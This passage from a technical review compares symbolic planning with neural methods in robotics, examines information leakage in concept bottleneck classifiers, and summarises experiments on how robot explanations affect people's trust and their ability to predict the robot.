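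A general vision-language model could do much of the planning without any learned symbols. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a picture of the start, a picture of the goal and the rules in words. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and 16% were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Duggan and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable planners, but GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may well do better. If the symbolic system's own skills had carried out GPT-5's plans, the combination would probably have solved about 80% of three-block puzzles (0.84 × 0.95). Replacing the planner would have lowered the success rate much less than replacing the skills did.

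### New goals and more objects

In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025) tested how much a symbolic planner contributed to generalisation. Their simulated robot learned predicates, operators and skills from complete demonstrations of building a bridge from blocks, serving tea and painting blocks. For comparison, they replaced the planner with a neural network that predicted the next skill from the current state and the goal. They tested both versions on new starting positions, then on new goals such as different combinations of tea, and finally on more objects than in training. The symbolic planner kept a high success rate throughout, while the neural version failed to generalise to new goals or to more objects.

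Their method for choosing predicates helps explain this. It groups relative positions that stay constant for a while, such as a cup resting on a tray, into candidate predicates. It then selects the set that maximises

(abstract states in the demonstrations) − α × (number of operators).

The first term favours predicates that divide a task into short, easily learned steps. The second penalises rules that fit only one demonstration, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A constraint also requires that the planner find no plan shorter than the demonstrated one, because a shortcut suggests that a predicate is missing. The same check would have exposed the faulty `exit` operator in Aiello and Georgievski's example, which let the agent leave through a locked door.

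Keller and colleagues also tried another way of selecting predicates, which produced more predicates and more complicated operators. That version did worse on new goals and larger numbers of objects. Having symbols is therefore not enough for generalisation, because symbols that fit the training examples too closely transfer poorly to new problems.

The alternative selection rule came from Shah, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *From Reals to Logic and Back*, whose own tests involved much larger increases in the number of objects:

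| Task | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Average plan length | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building with planks | 1–2 | 3–24 | 50 | 100% |
| Delivering items in a café | 1 | 3–8 | 74 | 100% |
| Packing cans | 1 | 2–4 | 20 | 96% |

These figures are not comparable with the Hanoi results. Shah and colleagues counted a test as a success when the software had computed a full sequence of movements, and they assumed that every movement has exactly its predicted result. At 99% reliability per step, a robot would finish a 50-step plan only about 61% of the time. An ordinary motion planner worked out the movements from exact object positions. The software could also add predicates during the tests if its existing ones failed, so the symbols from one or two planks were not always sufficient. The method also needed enough training data. With a fifth of the demonstrations, success in a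 smaller set of tests was 0% for planks and the café and 10% for packing. With two fifths, it was at least 92% on all three.

Lorang and colleagues ran their own Hanoi tests with up to seven blocks and five platforms, using rules learned from three of each. End-to-end networks trained from scratch could not solve even the basic puzzle after 500 full demonstrations. The symbolic system failed because some skills did not have their intended effect, and a few corrective demonstrations improved its results considerably. Liang and colleagues' robots likewise handled more blocks well but did less well with more cups, where the images were harder to judge.

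The forklift experiment shows that this works outside simulation. After ten demonstrations of each skill, Lorang and colleagues asked the forklift to take two pallets to two different places, which takes eight steps. No demonstration had included more than one skill. The planner found the right order in less than a second, and the forklift succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

In all these cases, the task was new but its parts were familiar. A planner can put known skills in a new order, and a predicate with slots applies to a twentieth plank as easily as to the second. The evidence in favour of symbols is strongest for this kind of novelty.

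### Newer models with a task graph

π0 is an old model by the standards of the field, so its scores are a poor guide to what current vision-language-action models can do on long tasks. Some researchers now combine a newer model with an explicit record of the task. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, joined π0.5 to a task graph and a memory. Each node of the graph contains an instruction, the conditions for starting it and signs of success that a camera can check. The graph determines which steps are allowed next, and π0.5 carries out the chosen one.

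So far the researchers have tested only single steps. They trained π0.5 on 231 episodes of a seven-step procedure for handling surgical instruments and scored it on five of the steps. With a coloured ring marking the relevant place in the camera image, the robot succeeded in 25 of 25 trials. A version trained to attend to the right place without a ring had the same score. When the researchers removed the ring from the first model's images, its score fell to 20 of 25. All five failures were among the ten trials where the robot was told to put something in the "highlighted" container although nothing was highlighted, so it did no better on those trials than if it had guessed.

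A robot can score perfectly on single steps and still often fail the whole procedure. A robot with an 89% chance of completing each step would score 25 out of 25 in about one in twenty such tests, but it would complete all seven steps only 44% of the time. Chavan and colleagues have not yet measured success on the whole procedure, or whether the graph helps the robot recover from mistakes.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for whole tasks, leaving out motor control. A vision-language model explores a simulated home and records facts such as which cupboard contains the apple. A language model then writes a plan, constrained by a PDDL model of the household. At each point, the software allows only continuations that spell an action whose preconditions hold, and a search compares the remaining plans.

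This method solved 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks on one benchmark and 90.3% to 97.8% on another, using open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. With it, the smallest model beat a 27-billion-parameter model that chose actions directly from images, by 32 percentage points on the first benchmark and 63 on the second. On the second benchmark, blocking invalid actions and searching each solved less than a third of tasks alone, but together they solved over 95%. Explicit rules remained useful with recent models, at least when the models were small and each action, such as opening a cupboard, worked as the rules predicted. Most remaining failures came from the exploration stage, where a model missed an object or recorded a wrong fact.

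### New places, objects and appearances

Symbols help much less when the parts of a task are new. Lorang and colleagues distinguish three cases for the forklift. When the task is known but the objects are in new positions, the system relies on coordinates relative to the vehicle, which would work without any symbols. When the steps come in a new order, it relies on the planner. When an object is new but of a known type, the operators still apply, but only if the perception software can find the object and estimate its position.

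The forklift had learned to unload pallets on the ground, and the researchers wanted it to unload them onto a truck bed about 1.7 metres up. The planner could treat the truck as another location without any change to its rules, but the skill had never raised a pallet that high. The symbols alone did not provide the new movement, so a person had to give one more demonstration and tell the system that it was a variant of unloading. This is far less work than retraining a whole controller.

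New types of object and new actions require new symbols too. A robot that can stack and carry but has never used a screwdriver has no predicate for "screwed in" and no operator that would make it true. Lorang and colleagues expect that a few more nodes and picture matches would usually be enough to extend the graph. An unusually shaped object of a familiar type can also cause problems, because the skills need an accurate estimate of where to grip it. Keller and colleagues leave new categories of object to future work.

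Changes in appearance affect the system before planning begins. Poor lighting sometimes stopped the forklift from detecting pallets properly. The vision-language model that replaced most of the human labelling was right 98% of the time when naming the demonstrated skill, but only 85% of the time when judging whether two pictures showed the same situation. People added three nodes to the graph by hand. Lorang and colleagues warn that the model could merge two situations that differ only in the angle of a bolt. The solver might then find no rules, or rules that leave out the distinction.

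The forklift also does not check its symbols as it works. After each skill, the software updates the list of facts with the operator's predicted effects. If a pallet has slipped off the forks, the list still shows the forklift carrying it, and the next step begins on that basis. The researchers consider this the most pressing problem because such an error can go unnoticed until the rest of the plan has failed.

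## Concept bottleneck models and the cost of readable features

The most direct measurements of what a system loses when its learned features are reduced to readable symbols come from outside robotics, from image classifiers called concept bottleneck models. These classifiers must base their answers on a list of human-named concepts, as the Pong agents did, but they have to learn to recognise those concepts in pictures.

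### Two stages and a correction

A common test is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with labels for attributes such as "has red wing". A neural network *g* turns a photograph *x* into a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. A simple second stage *f*, often a single layer of weights, receives only those scores and names the species:

*x* → *g* → *ĉ* → *f* → *ŷ*

Here *ĉ* and *ŷ* are the predicted concepts and answer, and *c* and *y* are the true ones. If *f* is a single layer, its weights show how much each concept counts for or against each species.

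People can also correct a concept's score and see whether the answer changes, which researchers call an intervention. Suppose the score for "hooked beak" is 0.2, but a birdwatcher can see the hook. The birdwatcher sets the score to 1, the second stage recalculates, and the answer may change from a finch to a shrike. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that interventions also let experts give hints. Before the model processes an X-ray, for example, a radiologist could tell it that the image shows bone spurs.

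Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. Developers can train the two stages separately on true labels, or train the first stage and then fit the second to its predictions. They can also train both together by minimising

λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the answer).

Joint training rewards any change to the scores that improves the answer, even if the change is unrelated to the concepts' names. A larger λ counteracts this. Because the model learns from concept labels, a score usually tracks its concept, unlike in many reasoning shortcuts. But the score can also carry other information, a problem called leakage.

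### Two bits in one score

Suppose a robot must pick up objects that are both graspable and red, but its only concept is "graspable". Four kinds of object are equally common:

| Object | Score for "graspable" | Rounded score | Should the robot pick it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graspable, red | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Graspable, blue | 0.8 | yes | no |
| Not graspable, red | 0.2 | no | no |
| Not graspable, blue | 0.1 | no | no |

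The rounded scores are always right, so a test of concept accuracy detects no error. But the unrounded score takes four equally likely values, so it carries two bits of information (log₂ 4). Rounding keeps one bit and removes the other, which is the colour. A second stage that picks up anything with an unrounded score above 0.85 is always right, while one that receives only a yes or no can be right at most 75% of the time.

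A person would probably read 0.8 as "80% likely to be graspable". Someone who can see that the blue object is graspable might then raise its score to 1. The robot would pick it up, which is the wrong answer even though the correction was true.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much the score and the true concept each reveal about the answer. For concept *i*, their concepts-task leakage score is

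CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the entropy of the answer, or the uncertainty about it in bits, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, H(y) is 0.81 bits because only one object in four calls for a "yes". The true concept supplies 0.31 of those bits and the score supplies all of them, which gives a leakage of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

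A second measure, interconcept leakage, shows whether the scores for two concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

If the robot also had a perfectly accurate `red` concept, its interconcept leakage with "graspable" would be 0.71, since colour and graspability are unrelated in the example.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead propose I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the answer once all the true concepts are known. This is 0.5 bits when "graspable" is the only listed concept and zero when `red` is added, because the two true concepts then determine the answer. The CTL score for "graspable" would still be 0.62. The two measures can therefore give different results for the same model, because only CTL counts information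 that belongs to another listed concept as leakage. Both are also hard to estimate for real networks. In tests on artificial data, Makonnen and colleagues' estimates mostly followed the amount of leakage they had introduced, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

### How much ordinary tests miss

Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of coloured shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the answers with perfect accuracy to three decimal places. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model stayed accurate, but the accuracy of the other, which was trained with a smaller λ, dropped by 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the CTL score correlated with the damage from such replacements, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The score was close to zero for "hard" models, whose stages are trained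 separately and pass on only yes-or-no values.

Weak supervision of the concepts is one cause of leakage, but raising λ never removed it completely. Leakage also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers took concepts off the list, and in seven of nine when the second stage was too simple for the task. A second stage with a single layer of weights is easy to read, but if the answer depends on a combination of concepts that the layer cannot express, training may hide the combination in the scores.

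Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the training objective is at fault. It rewards each part of the representation for containing all the information about its concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. The part reserved for "hooked beak" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective. They add a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that part *j* carries about the image beyond its concept. In practice, a small function predicts the representation from the true concept, and training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual representations.

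To see what had leaked, they left some known properties off the concept list and checked how far the representation reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the true concepts reveal:

| Images | Uncertainty removed, standard | With strong penalty | Accuracy, standard | With strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
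| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are extreme by design. The task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts carried little information about shape, so the standard model relied almost entirely on information outside the list. On the three sets of photographs, the penalty lowered task accuracy by two to four percentage points. It also removed much less of the leaked information than in the first two rows, especially on CIFAR-10, so these figures do not show the full loss of accuracy from a strict bottleneck. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any of the datasets.

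Almudévar and colleagues say that the drop in accuracy "should not be viewed negatively", because it shows that the model relies less on unlisted information. That is reasonable if the purpose is to explain decisions, but a user who mainly needs the species identified correctly would disagree.

### Giving the extra information its own channel

Developers can send information that the listed concepts don't cover to the second stage through a side channel of unnamed numbers, rather than letting it mix into the concept scores. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on this channel. They replace its contents with a value that is the same for every image, and the share of answers that stay the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score. A score of 60% means that four answers in ten change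 when the side channel stops carrying information about the image. With 1,000 test images, the formula they use gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, twice the margin stated in their example.

For concept bottleneck models, "interpretable" can mean either that people can follow the calculation from inputs to answer or that the inputs have meanings people know. A single layer of weights is interpretable in the first sense even if it puts all its weight on one unnamed number that already contains the answer. A neural network that works only from named concepts is interpretable in the second sense, but nobody can follow its calculation.

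Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on a task where the concepts were enough. They then added a penalty for answers that change without the channel. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces, the most accurate model with a single-layer second stage scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. With the penalty, the largest weights for the answer "young" moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Stronger penalties made models even less dependent on the channel but lowered accuracy further.

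Results differed on the task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and so determine the sum. Models with a neural second stage could be accurate without using the side channel. Those with a simple, readable second stage could be highly accurate only with the channel, and their accuracy was very low without it. A smaller example shows why. If a robot should act only when exactly one of two lights is on, no weighted sum of the two lights separates the cases where it should act from those where it should not. A side channel can supply the missing combination, such as "first on, second off", but better rules can also express it in readable form. When Debot and Marra gave one rule-based model rules from a decision tree, it became nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence.

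### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the fact that concept lists are almost never complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can predict every property that a future task will need. Language models can propose concepts cheaply, but classifiers built on these lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the list leaves out something the answer depends on, a strict bottleneck makes the model less accurate, however well it is trained. Developers must either accept the lower accuracy or let the missing information through the bottleneck.

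The second part of the argument is that critics call leaky models "uninterpretable" without defining the word in a way that anyone could test. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore used the measures that the field already relies on. One model had 22 named bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers, and the other was a strict model with the same 22 concepts:

| Measure | Leaky model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
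| Quality of concept predictions (ROC-AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Overlap with the strict model's five largest weights per species | 4.31 of 5 | 4.45 of 5 |

The strict model's figure in the last row is its overlap with a second copy trained from a different random start. By this measure, the leaky model used the concepts in almost the same way as the strict one. The leaky model also became more accurate as people corrected its concepts.

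Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm, since some leaky models barely respond to corrections, and proposes two conditions for "benign" leakage. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra channel *R* holds everything about the answer that the concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept sits in the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage both, the model also trains on its error in the answer after someone has replaced every concept with its true value. Without this additional training error, the leaky bird model shared only about two of the strict model's five largest weights.

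The final, practical argument is that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts often explain their own decisions only partly. If the strict model explains no more than the leaky one and is much less accurate, there seems to be no reason to choose it.

### What the dispute turns on

Parisini and colleagues also find that an incomplete list of concepts causes leakage, and nobody disputes that the extra information raises accuracy. The two sides disagree about what a strict model explains. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if a model works only from yes-or-no concepts, those concepts fully explain its prediction, even when it is wrong, though they cannot then explain the correct answer. A strict model's concepts therefore show why the system acted as it did, while a leaky model's concepts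 leave out part of the reason.

The overlap in the largest weights does not settle this either. The leaky model was right on about 26 more photographs in every hundred, so it must have had additional information. Five hundred small weights can together change an answer without any of them reaching the top five. Debot and Marra's score would test this directly, and it meets the demand for a falsifiable definition. They also warn that a model can respond well to corrections while still relying heavily on its side channel.

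Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a clinician who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade. Parisini and colleagues conclude that when the concepts are not enough and nobody can add more, the task does not suit this kind of model. Espinosa Zarlenga would keep the model and control this leakage. An explicit side channel would leave the grade readable, though the clinician still could not see what the channel contained.

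*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the more tractable question of whether corrections are safe. Its authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's senior co-authors. The paper proves that true corrections can make a model's error arbitrarily worse even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The second stage may have learned to compensate for a concept's usual mistakes with information from the side channel. If a person fixes the mistake, the compensation remains and pushes the answer too far.

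They also tested what happens when people correct only some of the concepts, as is usual when a model has dozens or hundreds. For each of 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, they trained three models and made corrections in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional training error, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was higher at some point than with no corrections. A new penalty, which applies whenever one more true correction increases the error, lowered that share to 51.4%. Accuracy on species stayed at about 78% throughout, and the concept predictions became slightly worse.

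Those percentages can make the harm seem larger than it is, because even a tiny increase makes a sequence "harmful". The new penalty cut the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004; models without either safeguard had an average increase of 0.0198 after all 50 corrections. But these are averages over many photographs, and a correction could do much more damage in a single case. The harm also grew as the concept list became less complete, and incomplete lists are the situation the defence of leakage is meant for. The evidence so far supports the defence's claim that leaky models can be accurate and correctable, but not its claim that its two conditions make leakage benign.

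### Geometry that the symbols leave out

Designers face a similar choice when they build robots that interpret instructions. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) places systems on a spectrum from hand-defined symbols to embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a network learns. A logical formula can express "avoid the red room" in a few characters, and existing tools can check a model of the robot against it or produce a counterexample. But symbols limit what the robot can represent. "Avoid the red room if it looks busy" can't be translated until somebody supplies a symbol for "busy". Embeddings are more flexible, but they need more training data, and it is harder to explain the resulting behaviour or guarantee that it is safe.

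When a robot handles objects, the information missing from its symbols is often geometric. The fact `(graspable cup)` doesn't specify where the handle points. Many hybrid robots, including Duggan and colleagues' Hanoi system, give the symbols to the planner and the positions to the skill that carries out each step. This is a side channel too, but a fairly harmless one, because the choice of step still depends only on readable facts. The side channel becomes a problem when geometry determines whether the plan can work, as when a cup stands too close to a wall for the gripper. One remedy is to plan at two levels, with a continuous model that checks the symbolic plan.

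Converting an image to symbols can also discard uncertainty. If a camera image makes it 55% likely that a block rests on the table and 45% likely that it rests on another block, a conventional planner receives only the first possibility, as a fact. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes a planner that keeps both possibilities and calculates with degrees of belief. Errors in the plan can also be used to adjust the network that interprets the image. On 100 problems with blurred images, the success rate was 59% when that network stayed fixed and 83% when planning could adjust it.

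Both figures come from the new planner, so the gain measures the effect of feedback from planning to perception, not the value of keeping degrees of belief. This feedback resembles the joint training that causes leakage, because the system can revise its perceptual beliefs to suit the plan. Wei and AbdAlmageed limit this by penalising departures from the original beliefs. A person who reads the beliefs afterwards would still need to know that the goal had influenced them.

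With clear pictures, the system solved all 100 problems either way. On a larger set of 600, it solved 596 whether it worked from pictures or received the true symbols. The right move in this puzzle depends only on which block rests on which, and the symbols record exactly that. The trade-off disappears when, as with the digit sums, I(Y; X | C) = 0, meaning that the raw input adds no information about the right answer once the concepts are known, and when the second stage can express the rule. Even then, training may need a penalty, since Debot and Marra's models used a side channel they did not need.

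Developers can check the condition before they build the system. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers on the true concept labels to see whether any is accurate enough. On five datasets with complete lists of concepts, such classifiers were at least 99.9% accurate. After the researchers removed some of the concepts, accuracy fell to between 66% and 84%. A robot's engineers could run a similar test by comparing how well the symbols and the raw sensor readings predict success in recorded attempts at each skill. Konidaris and colleagues' theorem identifies the symbols that would pass this test for a fixed set of skills. A new task can change the result. For example, "graspable" may be the only symbol a robot needs to clear a table, but it isn't enough if the robot is asked to take only the red objects.

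## A bottle-opening robot and what its explanations did for people

Engineers can measure how much information a set of symbols discards without human readers, but they need an experiment with people to learn whether readable symbols help them. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) ran one in *A tale of two explanations*, using a robot that opens medicine bottles. They measured the robot's performance separately from the effect of its explanations.

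Some medicine bottles have an ordinary cap. Others open only if someone pushes the cap down while twisting it, or pinches the lid at particular points. A video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing, so the demonstrators wore a glove with 26 force sensors. They gave 64 demonstrations, 29 with the ordinary bottle, 23 with the push-and-twist bottle and 12 with the pinch bottle.

### Learning the steps and the feel

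The researchers divided each demonstration into named actions such as grasp, push and twist. From these sequences, an algorithm learned a grammar, which specifies the orders in which actions can follow one another and how likely each choice is. It looks for the grammar *G* with the highest probability given the demonstrations *X*:

P(G | X) ∝ e^(−α‖G‖) ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | G).

The first factor is higher for smaller grammars (‖G‖ is the grammar's size and α is a constant), and the second is higher for grammars that make the observed sequences more likely. In one example grammar, the robot grasps the cap, pushes it with probability 0.6 or pinches it with probability 0.4, then twists and pulls.

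A grammar contains less information than a set of operators. It records that people push before they twist, but it has no precondition showing that they do so because of the lock.

The second part is a neural model of touch. The glove records the force and pose of a demonstrator's hand as 80 numbers, which one network compresses to eight. The robot's gripper supplies only four numbers, its position and three forces, so a second network estimates the eight numbers a human hand would have produced in the same situation. A third network uses those eight numbers and the current action to predict what a person would do next.

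A parser, a program that checks sequences against a grammar, multiplies each action's probability under the grammar by its probability under the touch model. Suppose the robot has grasped the cap. The grammar gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and pinching 0.4, while the touch model gives pushing 0.1 and pinching 0.6. Pushing scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and pinching scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the robot pinches, although pushing is more likely under the grammar alone. Any action the grammar rules out scores zero, whatever the touch model predicts.

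The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with the grammar alone, 31 times with touch alone and 31 times with both. Three of the bottles came from the demonstrations, and two were new, with similar mechanisms but a different feel. The article shows the success rates in a bar chart without printing the percentages, but according to its text, the combined system did best on every bottle. Overall, it did significantly better than the grammar alone (χ² = 10.1, p = 0.0015) and touch alone (χ² = 13.0, p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly (p = 0.72). If these tests pooled all 155 attempts per version, the combined system's lead over either part was at most about 20 percentage points.

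The grammar did slightly better than the touch model on the ordinary bottle, and the touch model did better on the pinch bottle. On new bottles, the grammar did about as well as on familiar bottles of the same kind, so what it had learned about the order of the steps carried over. The touch model did much worse on new bottles, so what it had learned about the feel of the caps mostly didn't carry over.

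Edmonds and colleagues designed the individual actions by hand and people named them, so the system was not fully bottom-up. The robot could put the actions in a new order but could not invent new ones. Every word in its explanations was therefore familiar to the people who read them.

### Five groups and the same videos

The researchers recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the touch display. The remaining 150 were in five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed once, but each group saw a different explanation:

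- no explanation
- a display of the planner's chosen actions, updated as the robot moved
- a picture of the gripper's palm, coloured from green for no force to red for strong force
- both displays together
- a short text after each video

The researchers wrote the text themselves. In one example from *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021), the robot's explanation for its success is that "I pushed on the cap three times and twisted the cap twice".

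Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted or believed that the robot had the ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new, successful attempt on the same bottle without any explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the next one from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The average results were:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly |
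|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Actions | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Actions and touch | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The action display significantly raised both trust and prediction accuracy, with or without the touch display, but the touch display alone raised neither. The text summary improved prediction accuracy by 11 percentage points but did not raise trust. *In Robots We Trust?* (2019), a press release from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, reports that the group without an explanation trusted the robot least, but the text group's average trust was slightly lower.

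The evidence is firmer for prediction than for trust, although the article emphasises trust. Five groups form ten pairs, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The two prediction gains from the action display would remain significant (p = 0.004 for the display alone and 0.002 with touch), but none of the differences in trust would, since their smallest p-value is 0.019.

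Part of the gain in prediction may come from vocabulary. The answer options were names of the planner's actions, such as "push", "pinch" and "twist". The text summary used some of these words too, while the coloured palm used none. Participants who had seen the words matched to movements had in effect practised for the test. Learning the vocabulary is still useful if people and machines are to share a language of symbols, as Kambhampati and colleagues propose.

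Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the text failed to build trust because it was less detailed than the live display and came after the robot had finished. The experiment varied detail, timing and format together, so it cannot separate their effects. A running commentary in words might have worked as well as the display.

Their main conclusion is that the parts of a robot that best foster trust need not be those that contribute most to its performance. The touch model contributed about as much as the grammar to opening bottles, and more on the pinch lock, yet adding its display to the action display raised trust by less than one point. But this finding concerns only one way of showing touch, a coloured palm that shows how hard the gripper is pressing but not what the robot infers from it. A message such as "the cap resists, so I will pinch it" might have raised trust more.

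When touch overrides the grammar, the action display also leaves out part of the reason for the decision, showing "pinch" but not the sensation that led to it. Participants trusted the robot more after seeing this partial explanation, and a fuller one raised their trust almost no further.

### What people want explained

Studies from 2025 and 2026 look more closely at the content of explanations. Two concern belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Engineers write the rules for these agents, so the agents' explanations resemble those of a hand-written planning model.

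Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people from universities to imagine a kitchen robot that behaves unexpectedly. Told to put used cups in the dishwasher, the robot goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, because it cannot do so with its hands full. (The cupboard robot had learned much the same constraint from its own attempts.) Participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

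| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The action alone | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | 3.34 |

The best-rated kind of explanation is close to what a planner can read from an operator's preconditions. Explanations that cited the overall goal were rated low, which suggests that a chain of causal links should not skip to its last step. People wanted explanations mainly when the robot surprised them, and each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. These are opinions about written scenarios with a still picture, and participants did not have to use the explanations in a task.

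In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether a shorter answer is better. Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you do that?" lists six reasons, including that the colleague with the good coffee machine is out. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of borrowing one?", only two reasons remain, that the agent had a card and that it prefers its own to somebody else's. In 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the typical length of contrastive answers stayed roughly constant once the full answers had more than ten reasons.

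Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and between 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.

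In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects the explanations were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations can also fail if they address the wrong alternative. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, and participants preferred the full explanation.

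The order of an explanation matters too. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), ten people guessed which of three goals a simulated warehouse robot was pursuing as it revealed its plan step by step, across 12 scenarios. When the software put the most informative steps first, they could identify the goal early. One of the two fixed orders needed half the plan to be as effective, and the other needed nearly all of it. The sample is tiny, but the result is easier to interpret than a rating because participants' guesses can be wrong.

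### Trust and the ability to catch a mistake

Trust is justified when it follows reliability, so that people rely on a robot when it is right and stop relying on it when it is wrong. The bottle experiment did not measure this, because the researchers did not compare the trust ratings with the robot's success rate. All five groups watched the same robot make the same attempts, so its ability was the same for every group. A rise in trust from 72 to 82 would bring people closer to the truth if the robot opens that bottle nine times in ten, but would make an overestimate worse if it opens it six times in ten.

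The researchers treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine whose behaviour they can foresee. But a person can predict every step of a routine that is about to fail, and the text summary improved prediction without raising trust ratings. Prediction is better evidence of understanding than a rating is, but the test used only a successful attempt, and participants were asked what the robot would do next, not whether that was the right thing to do.

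The study did not test whether participants could tell when the robot was wrong. They saw one failure, but were not asked when it began or what caused it. Testing this ability might rank the explanations differently. If the gripper slipped and never pressed the cap down, the action display would still show "grasp, push, twist", but the palm in the touch display would stay green when it should turn red. The touch display could therefore expose the fault, even though it did not increase trust.

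Winikoff's study has the same gap, because it treats both systems as trustworthy. Its results can show whether an explanation made people doubt a correct decision, but not whether one helped them notice an incorrect one. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.949 between people's trust in an assistive robot and their satisfaction with its explanations. Both scores come from questionnaires, and neither depends on whether the explanations were correct.

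The evidence is less encouraging when the system may be wrong. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Many participants followed its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who trusted a language model more were less likely to detect errors in its chains of reasoning.

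*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) shows how to measure whether an explanation improves people's judgement or only increases their trust. When an AI system's suggestion differed from a participant's first choice, the participant switched to it 48% of the time if the suggestion was right and 34% if it was wrong. An explanation helps only if it widens the gap between these figures, because raising both by ten points would increase trust without improving anyone's judgement.

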